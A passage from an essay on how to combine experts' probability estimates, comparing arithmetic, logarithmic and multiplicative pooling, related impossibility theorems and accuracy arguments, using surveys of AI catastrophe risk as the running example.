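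Mennen also worries about unreliable answers. One bad answer among a hundred can move the mean by at most a percentage point, but it can move the average of the log-odds by any amount. A commenter countered with a lottery in which nine people say that a ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket a very good investment. Another commenter then described a case with the same numbers in which the tenth person is right. The ten people estimate the chance that someone will, within a year, catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine work out how rarely a sequence of that length would turn up by chance, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Someone who saw only the ten numbers could not tell the two cases apart.

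Mennen also argues that decisions depend on probabilities, not on log-odds. If one engineer gives a bridge a 10% chance of collapsing today and an equally trusted colleague gives it one in a trillion, the logarithmic pool is about one in three million. Few people would rely on that figure and drive across, because they would worry that the first engineer had noticed something. The arithmetic mean of 5% reflects that worry better.

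The clearest case for the mean involves two coins. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1%, and a fair coin decides which of them to toss, so the chance of heads is 50%. The plain geometric mean gives 9.9% for heads and 9.9% for tails, though the two should sum to 100%. The logarithmic pool gives 50%, but only because 99% and 1% are symmetric around 50%. If the first coin instead lands heads 50% of the time, the true chance of heads is 25.5%, while the logarithmic pool gives 9.1%, as it did for the experts at 1% and 50%. Someone who used that figure to sell tickets paying $100 on heads for $9.10 each would lose about $16 a ticket on average.

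There is also a model in which the logarithmic pool does better. A commenter on Mennen's post simulated an event whose probability drifts up and down as news comes in, until the question resolves. Each expert checks the news once, at a random time, and reports the correct probability at that time. Nobody knows who checked last. The probability tends to move toward 0% or 100% over time, so the more extreme answers usually come from the people with the latest news. Averaging log-odds gives those answers more weight than averaging probabilities does, and in the simulation it did better across a wide range of settings, by a larger margin when the news was more volatile. Mennen first objected that the simulated experts were overconfident, then withdrew the objection. The commenter made only modest claims for the model and thought the choice of rule had to be settled empirically in each setting.

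The two sides therefore make different assumptions about the experts. The mean relies on the mixture reading, in which exactly one expert has the right model. The logarithmic pool does well if the experts are well calibrated (things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time) and if those with extreme answers tend to know more.

Neither assumption fits a survey about AI catastrophe very well. Someone who answers 5% has probably already allowed for the chance that the pessimists are right, so the answer isn't the output of a single model. But nobody has checked whether people who answer 0.1% are well calibrated about human extinction, and some of them may have given the question less thought than those who answered 5%. The panel of five's pooled 4.8% depends heavily on treating A's 0.1% as informed. If A had said 1%, like B, the pooled probability would have been 7.3%.

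## Why can no rule have every desirable property?

The mean has the marginalization property, and the logarithmic pool has external Bayesianity. In *A Conflict Between Two Axioms for Combining Subjective Distributions* (1984), Genest showed that the only pooling rules with both properties are dictatorial, which means they ignore every expert but one. A rule that had both properties and still used every expert's probabilities would settle much of the argument between the mean and the logarithmic pool.

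The theorem applies when there are at least three possible outcomes and the rule must accept any coherent set of opinions. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 1999) states it with unanimity preservation as an extra condition. Koliander and colleagues prove a version for probability densities that doesn't need this condition, so marginalization and external Bayesianity are enough to produce the result.

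Most of the proof is already in place. With three or more outcomes, marginalization and unanimity preservation force the pool to be linear, so it remains to find out which linear pools are externally Bayesian. Suppose one expert has weight *w* and disagrees with all the others, who agree among themselves. This expert gives the evidence a probability of *e*₁ beforehand and would give the event a probability of *q*₁ after seeing it. The others' figures are *e*₂ and *q*₂, and *ē* is the pooled probability of the evidence. Pooling before updating then gives a result that differs from updating before pooling by

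$$\frac{w(1-w)(e_1-e_2)(q_1-q_2)}{\bar{e}}$$

For the experts at 1% and 50%, this is the 27-point gap between 77% and 50%. For a rule to be externally Bayesian, the gap must be zero for every set of opinions, even when the experts disagree about both the evidence and the event. This is possible only if *w* is zero or one. The same argument applies to each expert's weight, and since the weights sum to one, a single expert must have all the weight.

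Weakening external Bayesianity doesn't help much. Koliander and colleagues consider a version in which experts may receive different evidence, and the pool only has to change as if it had received some single piece of evidence. Combined with marginalization, this weaker version allows dictatorial rules and rules that return a fixed answer whatever the experts think. They also note that dictatorship satisfies ten of the twelve axioms they study, so counting axioms is a poor way to choose a rule.

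### Two steps that everyone considers independent

Suppose an AI catastrophe requires two steps: developers build AI systems with harmful goals, and nobody manages to stop those systems. An optimist gives each step 10% and a pessimist gives each 90%. Both consider the steps independent, so the optimist's probability for both is 1% and the pessimist's is 81%.

The linear pool gives each step a probability of 50% and both together 41%. If the steps were independent in the pool, the probability of both would be 50% × 50% = 25%. So in the pool each step makes the other more likely, even though the experts agree that neither does.

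The gap equals *w*(1 − *w*) times the experts' difference on one step times their difference on the other. Here that is ½ × ½ × 0.8 × 0.8, or 16 percentage points. The earlier formula is the same except that it also divides by *ē*. In both cases, if the linear pool is wrong, it is because the expert who gives a higher probability to one thing also gives a higher probability to another.

A pooling rule preserves independence if events that every expert considers independent are always independent in the pool. In *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, Lehrer and Wagner (1983) proved that with three or more outcomes, only dictatorial rules preserve independence and also meet two other conditions. The first is eventwise independence for single outcomes, which means that the pooled probability of each outcome depends only on the experts' probabilities for that outcome. The second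 is that an outcome to which every expert gives zero probability also gets zero in the pool.

Those two conditions already force the pool to be linear. With four outcomes, the example of the two steps then completes the proof, because the gap disappears for every possible disagreement only if *w* is zero or one. With three outcomes, Lehrer and Wagner have one expert give them 0, ½ and ½, while everyone else gives ½, ½ and 0. Each expert is certain of either "the first or second" or "the second or third", which makes those two events independent for everyone. They stay independent in the pool only if

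$$\left(1-\frac{w}{2}\right)\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{w}{2}\right)=\frac{1}{2}$$

and the only solutions are again zero and one.

The logarithmic pool seems to do better. It gives 25% to each of the four combinations of the two steps, so each step gets 50% and both together get 25%. But as Pennock and Wellman report, Genest and Wagner proved in 1987 that with five or more outcomes, no rule that satisfies the likelihood principle, including the logarithmic pool, can preserve every agreed independence unless it is dictatorial.

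Dividing catastrophe into two kinds is enough to reach five outcomes. Suppose the optimist thinks 90% of catastrophes would be extinctions and the pessimist thinks only 10% would be.

| | Extinction | Disempowerment without extinction | Harmful goals, but stopped | No harmful goals, but no way to stop them | Neither step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimist | 0.9% | 0.1% | 9% | 9% | 81% |
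| Pessimist | 8.1% | 72.9% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Logarithmic pool | 8.3% | 8.3% | 27.8% | 27.8% | 27.8% |

Both experts still consider the steps independent. The logarithmic pool now gives each step a probability of 44.4%. If the steps were independent in the pool, the probability of both would be 19.8%, but the pooled probability is 16.7%.

The general proof starts from a table like this one. When two steps are independent, the probabilities of three of their four combinations determine the fourth's ratio to them. If the experts move probability between extinction and disempowerment without changing their totals for catastrophe, the likelihood principle keeps the pooled probabilities of the last three columns in the same proportions. Independence then requires the pooled total for catastrophe to stay the same too. The contributions of extinction and disempowerment must therefore have the same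 sum however the experts divide probability between them, which leads back to Cauchy's equation. The rule has to be linear, except perhaps for an added constant, and Genest and Wagner showed that the only such rules left are dictatorial.

Independence preservation covers every pair of events that can be defined from the outcomes. Koliander and colleagues propose a weaker condition, factorization preservation. If every expert's distribution is the product of a function of one variable and a function of another, the pooled distribution must be such a product too. The logarithmic pool always satisfies this condition, because multiplying products of this form gives another product of the same form. Factorization preservation applies to the two steps if the outcomes describe nothing else. It doesn't apply to the table, because the table also includes the kind of catastrophe, which isn't a function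 of either step alone.

Pennock and Wellman show that no non-dictatorial rule that satisfies the likelihood principle and unanimity preservation can guarantee independence even among a short list of named events. The logarithmic pool, for example, can fail when two events are independent but a third depends on both, though it does preserve independence between one event and some of the others given all the rest. Wagner (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, finds that rules that give peers equal weight can almost never preserve all independence, but that looser restrictions on pooling allow a method that preserves it for a fixed, finite list of variables. For the optimist and the pessimist, an organizer could pool each step separately and multiply the results, which gives 25%.

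### Pooling the steps or pooling the conclusions

Many estimates of AI risk multiply the probabilities of a series of steps. In a 2021 report on the danger from power-seeking AI systems, Joseph Carlsmith broke the risk into six steps, each conditional on those before it, and originally estimated it at about 5% by 2070. In 2022, an entrant in an essay contest on AI risk asked 42 people for probabilities for an adapted version of these steps. The entrant then built 5,000 artificial estimates, each by taking the probability for every step from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplying the results.

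| | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplying each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Multiplying answers from random respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |

The two means differ for the same reason that 41% and 25% do. When each step's answer comes from a separately chosen person, the expected product is the product of the average answers. Mixing respondents is therefore the same as pooling the steps, apart from some missing answers and sampling noise, while the 17.3% comes from pooling the conclusions. Most of the drop from 17.3% to the essay's headline figure of 1.6% comes from replacing the mean with the geometric mean of odds, which would have lowered the estimate to 2.3% without any mixing.

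A commenter objected with a more extreme case. One person gives each of the six steps 10%, which multiplies to one in a million, and another gives each 99%, which multiplies to 94%. The mean of their conclusions is 47%, whereas averaging each step and then multiplying gives 2.6%. The commenter thought that people who differ in the same direction on every step probably have different models of the world, and that it is a mistake to treat their answers as six unrelated disagreements. The essay's author replied that the correlations in the survey were mostly confined to one step, and that an error of about 50% mattered little when the uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude. That is a reasonable defence of 1.6% as a rough figure. But anyone who prefers the mean has to choose between 9.6% and 17.3%, and the objection seems a good reason to choose 17.3%.

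The direction of the effect also depends on how someone breaks down the question. Another commenter expected much higher estimates from a model with many separate routes to catastrophe. If the answers of 10% and 99% had been about each of six things that must all go right to avoid catastrophe, averaging the answers for each and multiplying the six averages would have implied a 97% chance of catastrophe.

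When a survey averages conditional steps, the result can also depend on the order of the questions, as Pennock and Wellman show with two events, A and B. Two experts give A probabilities of 20% and 80%. If A happens, they give B 40% and 80%, and if it doesn't, they give B 60% and 30%. Their overall probabilities for B are therefore 56% and 70%. Averaging their answers to each of the three questions and then combining the averages gives 52.5% for B, which is lower than either expert's probability. If the survey had started with B, the same opinions would have given an average of 63%.

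If a rule pools each step separately, its result depends on the order unless the rule is dictatorial or fails to preserve unanimity. For the order not to matter, the rule must be able to pool an event's probability using only the experts' probabilities for that event. It must also be able to pool the event's probability given all the other events using only the experts' values for that conditional probability. Pennock and Wellman point out that these requirements are essentially marginalization and external Bayesianity, so Genest's theorem applies.

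### Which condition to give up

Independence preservation is the easiest property to give up. Lehrer and Wagner use the example of a horse race. Suppose everyone gives horses *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* chances of 4/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 2/9. The chance that *a* or *b* wins is 2/3, and the chance that *b* or *c* wins is 1/3. Their product is 2/9, which is the chance that *b* wins, so the two events are independent. But this is only a coincidence of the numbers, and nobody would mind if a pool made the events slightly dependent.

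Lehrer and Wagner were replying to Robert Laddaga, who thought that people usually have theoretical reasons for considering events independent. They accepted this for some cases, such as repeated trials. Jehle and Fitelson (2009) list several candidate requirements for peers who revise their credences after disagreeing, and one is that the peers preserve any conditional independence they agreed on. The steps in an AI risk model are more like Laddaga's cases than the horse race, since experts who call two steps independent usually mean that neither affects the other.

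Even so, 41% can be the right answer. Suppose either the optimist or the pessimist has the right model, with equal probability. The pessimist was nine times as confident that developers would build systems with harmful goals, so if they do, the chance that the pessimist is right rises from 50% to 90%. The probability that nobody stops the systems then rises from 50% to 82%. Multiplying this by the 50% chance that developers build such systems gives 41%. The systems' goals don't affect whether anyone can stop them, but the two steps are dependent in the pool because learning about one is evidence about which expert is right. The 25% figure would be right if being correct about one step were unrelated to being correct about the other.

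Giving up marginalization is a more serious loss. If two experts agree that catastrophe has a probability of 20% but disagree about its kind, the pooled probability of catastrophe can be 3.4%. An organizer who uses the logarithmic pool therefore has to defend the list of outcomes as well as the rule.

External Bayesianity requires a group's pooled opinion to change as one rational person's would. But it's not obvious why a group, which isn't a person, should follow rules meant for individual credences. If a survey mean only describes a sample, it need not follow Bayes' rule. This objection is weaker if someone intends to act on the number, because that person needs coherent beliefs and a consistent way of changing them.

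In the statistician Dennis Lindley's approach, as Pennock and Wellman describe it, a real or fictitious decision-maker called a supra-Bayesian treats the experts' answers as evidence and updates on them by Bayes' rule. The result is coherent because it is one person's opinion, whether or not it satisfies any axiom about pooling. But the decision-maker needs a prior and a view about how likely every possible combination of answers would be under each outcome, and nobody has such a view for a survey with 1,321 respondents.

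### Letting the weights change

A less demanding option is to keep the linear pool and change its weights as evidence arrives. For the experts at 1% and 50%, changing the weights to 17% and 83% gave 77% whether updating came before or after pooling. The pool also still satisfies marginalization, because at any given time it is a weighted mean with the same weights for every event.

This doesn't contradict Genest's theorem, which is about rules that use only the experts' current probabilities. Such a rule has to treat two experts at 9.2% and 90.9% the same whether they have just updated from 1% and 50% or have held those opinions for years. Reweighting also uses the probabilities they had given to the evidence. Similarly, in Bayesian model averaging, statisticians fit several models to the same data and weight each by its probability given those data. According to Koliander and colleagues,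 this method is common in economics, ecology and the study of evolutionary trees.

For AI risk, someone would still have to choose the starting weights, and the weights can change quickly. If the same two experts received a second piece of evidence as strong as the first, the weights would become 4% and 96%, and the pooled probability would be 97%. That would be correct if one of the two models were right. But an expert can be good at predicting what next year's AI systems will do and still be wrong about human extinction.

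Fixed weights cause no trouble if the experts agreed on how likely the evidence was, because the two orders then give the same result. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus in Motion*, use this fact in a method where the group learns only about claims to which all its members had given the same probability. In their example, three people give 70% to the claim that an ageing population is straining healthcare and pensions, but disagree about whether their country needs new immigration policies. After they learn that the claim is true, the mean probability that the country needs the policies is 66.7% in either order. *Consensus in Motion* also shows that the method keeps working as the group learns further claims of this kind.

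It can't help the experts at 1% and 50%, though. They agree that the evidence is ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming, so the expert at 50% must have considered the evidence more likely than the expert at 1% did. On a yes/no question, people who interpret relevant evidence the same way can have given it the same probability only if they already agreed on how likely the answer was to be yes.

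Organizers can also avoid the theorems by reporting a range of probabilities instead of pooling them into one.

### When a p(doom) question escapes the conflict

The conflict doesn't arise when a survey asks only whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Marginalization can't fail because there are no separate kinds of catastrophe to add up, and there is no second event whose independence from the first must be preserved. The logarithmic pool and the median of an odd number of experts are both externally Bayesian on such a question, so they meet every condition.

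Adding a condition brings the conflict back. Suppose a survey asks how likely catastrophe is if governments don't regulate AI. One expert thinks there is a 20% chance that they won't, and a 10% chance of catastrophe in that case. Another gives 80% and 50%. The mean of the conditional probabilities is 30%. But the mean probability that governments don't regulate AI and catastrophe happens is 21%, and the mean probability that they don't regulate it is 50%. Dividing 21% by 50% gives a conditional probability of 42% instead of 30%, so a report that published all three averages would be inconsistent.

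When experts forecast catastrophe by several deadlines, the logarithmic pool can give different results depending on whether their probabilities are pooled before or after updating on a deadline that has passed. This can happen even though each deadline includes the earlier ones, and the theorems that force a linear pool don't apply to questions nested in this way. Suppose one expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% by 2030 and 20% by 2040, and another puts it at 50% and 80%. Applying the logarithmic pool to each deadline separately gives 25% and 50%. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, updating the pooled forecast gives a 33% chance of one by 2040. Updating each expert's forecast first gives 11% and 60%, and the logarithmic pool of those is 30%.

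An analyst can get 30% in either order by pooling three possibilities together: catastrophe by 2030, catastrophe between 2030 and 2040, and no catastrophe by 2040. But this makes the pooled probability of catastrophe by 2030 28% instead of 25%, only because the survey also included a question about 2040.

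## Does an average contain the experts' combined evidence?

Two experts both start out thinking AI catastrophe has a 10% chance. Each then finds separate evidence for it and moves to 20%. The mean, median and logarithmic pool of their answers are all 20%, but someone who had seen both bodies of evidence would say 36%. Each body of evidence multiplied the odds by 2.25, from 1:9 to 1:4, and multiplying by 2.25 twice takes the odds from 1:9 to 9:16, or 36%.

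Any rule that preserves unanimity has to return 20% here. The alternative is to treat the experts' answers as evidence, as Lindley's supra-Bayesian does. For a listener with an opinion of their own, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{reports} \mid \text{catastrophe})}{P(\text{reports} \mid \text{no catastrophe})}$$

How much an expert's report should change a reader's estimate depends on who makes it. If Expert E says 70% about every new technology, E would say 70% about AI whether or not it will cause a catastrophe, so E's report should not change the estimate.

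Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, trace this approach to work by Robert Winkler in 1968 and Peter Morris in the 1970s. They accept it as the correct standard, but doubt that people have the opinions it requires, even about a single expert. Someone who has just met a professor from a distant university has no settled view about how likely that professor was to say 20%. The number of possibilities also grows quickly. A listener who hears two people's probabilities for two propositions, each in multiples of 10%, needs opinions about more than 300,000 possibilities. For the panel of five, with answers in whole percentages, there are about 21 billion. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, add that the updates must account for every way the experts' opinions depend on one another,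 which makes the general problem computationally intractable.

### The multiplicative pool

The calculation becomes easy under two assumptions. First, the listener and all the experts started from the same prior, with odds *o*₀. Second, the experts' evidence is conditionally independent, which means that if we knew whether catastrophe would happen, learning one expert's evidence would not help us predict another's.

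Bayes' rule says that expert *i*'s current odds, *o*ᵢ, are the prior odds times the strength of that expert's evidence. The listener can therefore work out the strength of the evidence without seeing it, by dividing *o*ᵢ by *o*₀. Because the evidence is conditionally independent, these strengths multiply, and the listener applies all of them to the prior:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = o_0 \times \frac{o_1}{o_0} \times \frac{o_2}{o_0} \times \cdots \times \frac{o_n}{o_0} = \frac{o_1 o_2 \cdots o_n}{o_0^{\,n-1}}$$

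This is the multiplicative pool with a correction for the shared prior. Every expert's odds include the prior, so multiplying them counts it *n* times, and the division removes the extra *n* − 1 copies. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove in *Pooling, Products, and Priors* that under these assumptions the result is exactly what the listener would believe after updating on all the evidence.

The table applies the formula to the panel of five, whose answers are 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%. The middle columns show how much each expert's evidence must have multiplied the odds.

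| Shared prior | A | B | C | D | E | Combined probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.10 | 1 | 5.2 | 25 | 231 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.19 | 1 | 4.8 | 44 | 4% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 2.3 | 21 | 0.2% |

The same five answers support near-certainty, a small risk or a very small one, depending on the prior, which none of the experts reported. Surprisingly, a higher prior gives a lower combined probability. C's answer of 5% means that C found evidence for catastrophe if everyone started at 1%, but evidence against it if everyone started at 10%. Raising the prior weakens the evidence for catastrophe implied by all five answers, while the prior itself enters the result only once.

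Writing *g* for the odds that the logarithmic pool gives makes the sensitivity easier to see:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = g\left(\frac{g}{o_0}\right)^{n-1}$$

For the panel, *g* corresponds to 4.8%. If the prior was also 4.8%, the experts' evidence cancels out and the combined probability is 4.8%. If the prior was anything else, the formula raises the ratio of *g* to the prior odds to the fourth power. With the 2023 survey's 1,321 respondents, the power would be 1,320. If their logarithmic pool were 5%, a shared prior of 4.9% would make catastrophe virtually certain and a prior of 5.1% would virtually rule it out. Neither result is credible, so the respondents can't each have a separate, conditionally independent body of evidence about AI risk.

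The experts may not have shared a prior. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that a listener who knows each expert's own prior can divide that out instead. If E had started at 60%, E's evidence would contribute a factor of only 1.6, but if E had started at 1%, it would contribute 231. A listener who doesn't know the priors and simply multiplies combines the priors as well as the evidence. Surveys about AI catastrophe don't usually ask for a prior, and many respondents would struggle to give one, because few people form an opinion about human extinction before seeing any of the evidence.

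### Multiplying without the prior

Easwaran and colleagues propose a shortcut called Upco that doesn't require the experts' priors. The listener multiplies their own odds by each expert's reported odds. This gives the same answer as Bayes' rule if the listener thinks an expert's chance of reporting *q* is proportional to *q* when the claim is true and to 1 − *q* when it is false.

Part of Upco's appeal is that it lets agreement strengthen an opinion. Easwaran and colleagues use an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident that a dose is right and an equally good colleague independently arrives at 96%. Averaging would slightly lower the doctor's confidence, even though the colleague has just confirmed the dose. Upco raises it to 99.9%. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy and consider averaging flawed for lacking it.

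However, the shortcut can move the listener in the wrong direction when the claim started out unlikely. Upco treats 50% as the neutral report, so anything lower counts as evidence against the claim. A listener who gives catastrophe 10% and hears an expert say 20% would drop to 2.7%. Multiplying the panel's five odds without correction gives about one in 3.2 million. Easwaran and colleagues offer Upco only as a heuristic and describe a modified version for people who share background knowledge. Anyone who applies Upco to p(doom) needs a modification like this.

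Multiplying also has the advantage that the order in which a reader meets the experts doesn't matter. A reader who instead adopts the first answer and then moves halfway toward each new one ends at 41% when reading the panel from A to E, but at 6.6% when reading from E to A. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, show that Upco is the only standard rule that avoids this dependence on order when the new opinion also affects the reader's opinions on other matters.

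### When the experts have read the same papers

Suppose that five experts all say 20% and that their shared prior was 10%. If each has separate evidence, the multiplicative pool gives 86%. If all five got to 20% by reading the same papers, there is only one body of evidence, and the answer is 20%. If they belong to two research groups, each with its own evidence that all its members have seen, the answer is 36%, the same as for two experts with separate evidence. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) analyses how many independent experts a group of dependent ones is worth.

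Dietrich and List advise averaging log-odds when information is shared and multiplying odds when it is private. In the purest case of shared information, experts start from the same prior, read the same papers and interpret them in the same way, so they all report the same number. Averaging their log-odds gives that number, but so does taking the mean or median of their probabilities, which means this case doesn't favour one of these methods over the others.

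The panel's answers run from 0.1% to 70%, so its members must have had different priors, seen different evidence or interpreted the same evidence differently. Because AI researchers can all read the same published arguments, I expect differences in priors and interpretation to explain much of the spread among them. Multiplicative pooling would then wrongly count five interpretations of the same literature as five independent pieces of evidence.

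Most real groups of experts share only some of their evidence. If everyone has seen the same public evidence and the private evidence is conditionally independent given the public part, the formula works once the prior odds are replaced with the odds that the public evidence alone supports. In the opening example, if the public evidence supports 15%, two experts at 20% together support 26% instead of 36%. The first column of the panel's table can likewise be read as the probability that the public evidence supports. Anyone using the formula must then decide whether the public literature on AI risk supports 1%, 5% or 10%, which is much of what they hoped to learn from the experts.

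A fixed adjustment can't replace that knowledge. Tammet and colleagues simulated two sources that each saw one shared observation and one private one. They pooled the sources' probabilities by multiplying both log-odds by the same factor and adding the results. The right factor is 1 when the evidence is fully separate and one half when it is fully shared. With half of the evidence shared, 0.6 worked best, but no factor gave the correct probabilities, because the right correction depended on what the shared observation was.

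Even separate data may not be conditionally independent. Suppose catastrophe has a 10% chance overall and a 20% chance if AI progress turns out to be fast. Two experts use different datasets to establish, correctly, that progress is fast, and each says 20%. The multiplicative pool gives 36%, but the right answer is 20%, because both experts have learned the same fact. Pettigrew and Weisberg's favourite cases avoid this difficulty because they concern chances, such as the bias of a coin. Given the bias, one person's tosses are independent of another's. Knowing whether a catastrophe occurs doesn't make the evidence independent in this way, since many different studies bear on the outcome through the same few intermediate questions.

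### How much evidence the logarithmic pool keeps

When experts share a prior and have separate evidence, the multiplicative pool adds up their evidence, while the logarithmic pool averages it, as in the example of the two people tossing a coin. With a 1% prior, the panel's combined evidence multiplies the odds by about 2,950. The logarithmic pool multiplies them by the fifth root of that, or 4.9.

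Pettigrew and Weisberg generalize the coin result, in which the pool reflected only half of the tosses. Suppose a rule multiplies two people's probabilities for each possible bias, raises the product to the power α and rescales. The result is the opinion of someone who saw a fraction α of the combined data. The logarithmic pool uses α = ½, and Upco uses α = 1.

One reason to accept the loss is that averaging avoids double-counting evidence when people pool their opinions repeatedly. Suppose two people toss a coin once each, pool their opinions, then toss and pool again. One sees heads and then tails, and the other sees tails both times, so a quarter of the tosses are heads. With α = 1, the second round of pooling counts the first two tosses twice, as if the pair had seen two heads in six tosses. With α = ½, the proportion stays at one quarter however often they pool. The multiplicative pool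 can avoid the error only if people remember what they have learned from each other. AI researchers have been reading one another's estimates for years, so their answers probably resemble the later rounds more than the first.

The philosopher Igor Douven simulated communities of 50 people trying to learn a coin's bias. The communities did best when people averaged their log-odds and overreacted to their own tosses, giving extra weight to whichever hypothesis best fitted them. Pettigrew and Weisberg explain that averaging among 50 people reduces each person's evidence to a fiftieth of its strength, and the overreaction partly makes up for this. They prove that the best policy in that setting is for everyone to treat each toss as 50 identical tosses and then average.

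An analyst could try to restore the lost evidence by extremizing, which moves the pooled probability away from 50%. This would lower the panel's 4.8%, but if every expert started at 1%, restoring the evidence should raise it.

### What the wrong rule costs

Tammet and colleagues measured the effect of using one rule in a situation suited to another. They simulated two reports and an outcome from a known process, so the correct probability is also known. The table shows how much each rule loses compared with the correct probability, in bits per forecast. For example, suppose a gambler bets at even odds and divides all their money between yes and no according to the forecast. At a loss of 0.089 bits per round, they end 100 rounds with about 1/478 of the money they would have had using the correct probabilities.

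| How the two reports arise | Mean | Logarithmic pool | Multiplicative pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of two alternatives applies, and each report is right for one of them | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Separate evidence and a shared prior of 50% | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| The same, but both experts report twice the log-odds their evidence supports | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

In the first row, the mean is interpreted as a mixture. In the third row, the logarithmic pool is exactly right because the experts' overconfidence offsets the evidence lost in pooling. With five experts and a 50% prior, this requires each expert to overstate their log-odds fivefold.

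The losses in the first two rows are similar in size but come from different mistakes. A gambler who averages separate evidence is too cautious but still makes money, at about four fifths of the best possible rate, while one who multiplies when only one alternative applies is too confident and loses money. That seems a fair reason to prefer averaging when nobody knows how the reports arose. The simulations used only two sources, and the dangers are greater with the five-expert panel. If the right answer were 4.8%, a single forecast of 97% would have an expected loss of more than 4 bits.

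Counting correct yes/no answers would not reveal any of this. For two reports, all three rules give more than 50% exactly when the reports sum to more than 100%, so they always give the same yes/no answer. Their answers differ on whether a risk exceeds 5% or 20%, and decisions about catastrophes usually depend on thresholds like those.

### Can someone defer to two experts and average them?

There is a separate argument that averaging is often not a possible response to learning experts' opinions. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent combination of experts' opinions*, define an expert as someone who shares the listener's view of the world but knows more, so that the listener would adopt the expert's opinion on hearing it. The difficulty arises when the listener has two such experts.

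Suppose a listener gives catastrophe 10%. Each of two experts will say either 8% or 12%, with equal chances, and neither answer helps predict the other. The first says 12%, so the listener moves to 12%. A listener who plans to average the two answers will then stay at 12% if the second expert also says 12%, and move to 10% if the second says 8%. These outcomes are equally likely, so the listener's expected future credence is 11%. But a coherent person's expected future credence must equal their current credence, which here is 12%. A coherent plan is to move to 14% if both experts say 12%, to 10% if they disagree, and to 6% if both say 8%.

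The conflict remains even if the experts' answers are related, unless the listener is certain that the experts will never disagree. Suppose the first expert gives the highest number that either expert might give, and the listener adopts it. If the second expert might give a lower number, averaging could lower the listener's credence but never raise it, so the credence they expect to end up with would be lower than their current credence. To avoid this, the listener must be certain that the second expert will give the highest number too. The same holds with the experts swapped, so whenever one gives the highest number, both do. With that case set aside, the same argument applies to the next highest number, and so on down.

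This version assumes finitely many possible answers. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, proves the result for weighted averages without that assumption, by showing that the expected squared difference between the two forecasts must be zero. According to Pettigrew and Weisberg, Snow Zhang extended the finite case to every rule whose result always lies strictly between two differing reports. On a yes/no question, these rules include the logarithmic pool. With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic pool can fall outside the range of the reports, as it did when two experts each gave catastrophe 20% and their combined evidence ruled it out. This allowed Baccelli and Stewart to find cases where it matches Bayes' rule.

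The multiplicative pool can give a probability outside that range even on a yes/no question. If two experts start from the listener's prior and gather conditionally independent evidence, the listener can defer to either one alone and use the multiplicative pool after hearing both. Some linear formulas also allow this. The plan of 14%, 10% and 6% adds the two reports and subtracts the 10% prior, which gives the prior a negative weight. This fits the finding by Dawid and colleagues that the weights in a linear pool of such experts can't all be positive. Richard Bradley's 2018 conclusions seemed to contradict their results, but Dawid and Mortera (2020), in *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools*, found a mathematical error that invalidates Bradley's main result. The argument from the highest number doesn't rely on that result.

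One reply is to let the weights depend on what the experts say. Gallow answers with a case in which a listener knows that each of two forecasters will give rain a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3. A listener who defers to each forecaster alone, and to both when they agree, must be certain that they will agree, regardless of what the listener would do if they disagreed.

Gallow would instead give up deferring to each forecaster separately. A listener could adopt 1/3 when both forecasters say 1/3 and 1/2 when they differ, but 5/12 after hearing only one forecast of 1/3, because the other might be higher. Another option is to rank the forecasters and ignore the lower-ranked one whenever they disagree. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, also consider weaker forms of trust, and point out that under the original conditions, whether a listener can fully trust one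 expert oddly depends on facts about the other.

The mixture reading also gives Gallow's 5/12. Someone who thinks that one of two forecasters is right, with equal chances, and who hears only one forecast, 1/3, should average it with the forecast they expect from the other, which in this example is 1/2. The mixture reading gives the mean an epistemic justification whenever its assumptions hold. Dietrich and List therefore go too far in holding that linear pooling can have a procedural justification, as a fair way to give everyone a say, but not an epistemic one.

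Readers of a p(doom) survey rarely defer to each respondent. If a reader thinks exactly one of the five panelists is right, with each equally likely to be the one, and expects the four besides E to average 10%, then the reader should move to 22% after hearing only E's 70%.

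## Do accuracy arguments favour averaging?

The mean of the panel's answers is certain to be more accurate than the panelists are on average, whether or not AI causes a catastrophe. Accuracy here is usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| | Score if no catastrophe | Score if catastrophe |
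| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A (0.1%) | 0.000 | 0.998 |
| Expert B (1%) | 0.000 | 0.980 |
| Expert C (5%) | 0.003 | 0.903 |
| Expert D (20%) | 0.040 | 0.640 |
| Expert E (70%) | 0.490 | 0.090 |
| Average of the five scores | 0.107 | 0.722 |
| Score of the mean (19.2%) | 0.037 | 0.653 |

Before rounding, the mean gains 0.070 in both columns. Each expert's error is the gap between their answer and the mean, plus the mean's own error. When the errors are squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

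$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-t)^2=(\bar p-t)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

where *t* is the outcome and *p̄* is the mean. The left side is the experts' average score, and the first term on the right is the score of the mean. The last term is the variance of the answers, which doesn't depend on what happens.

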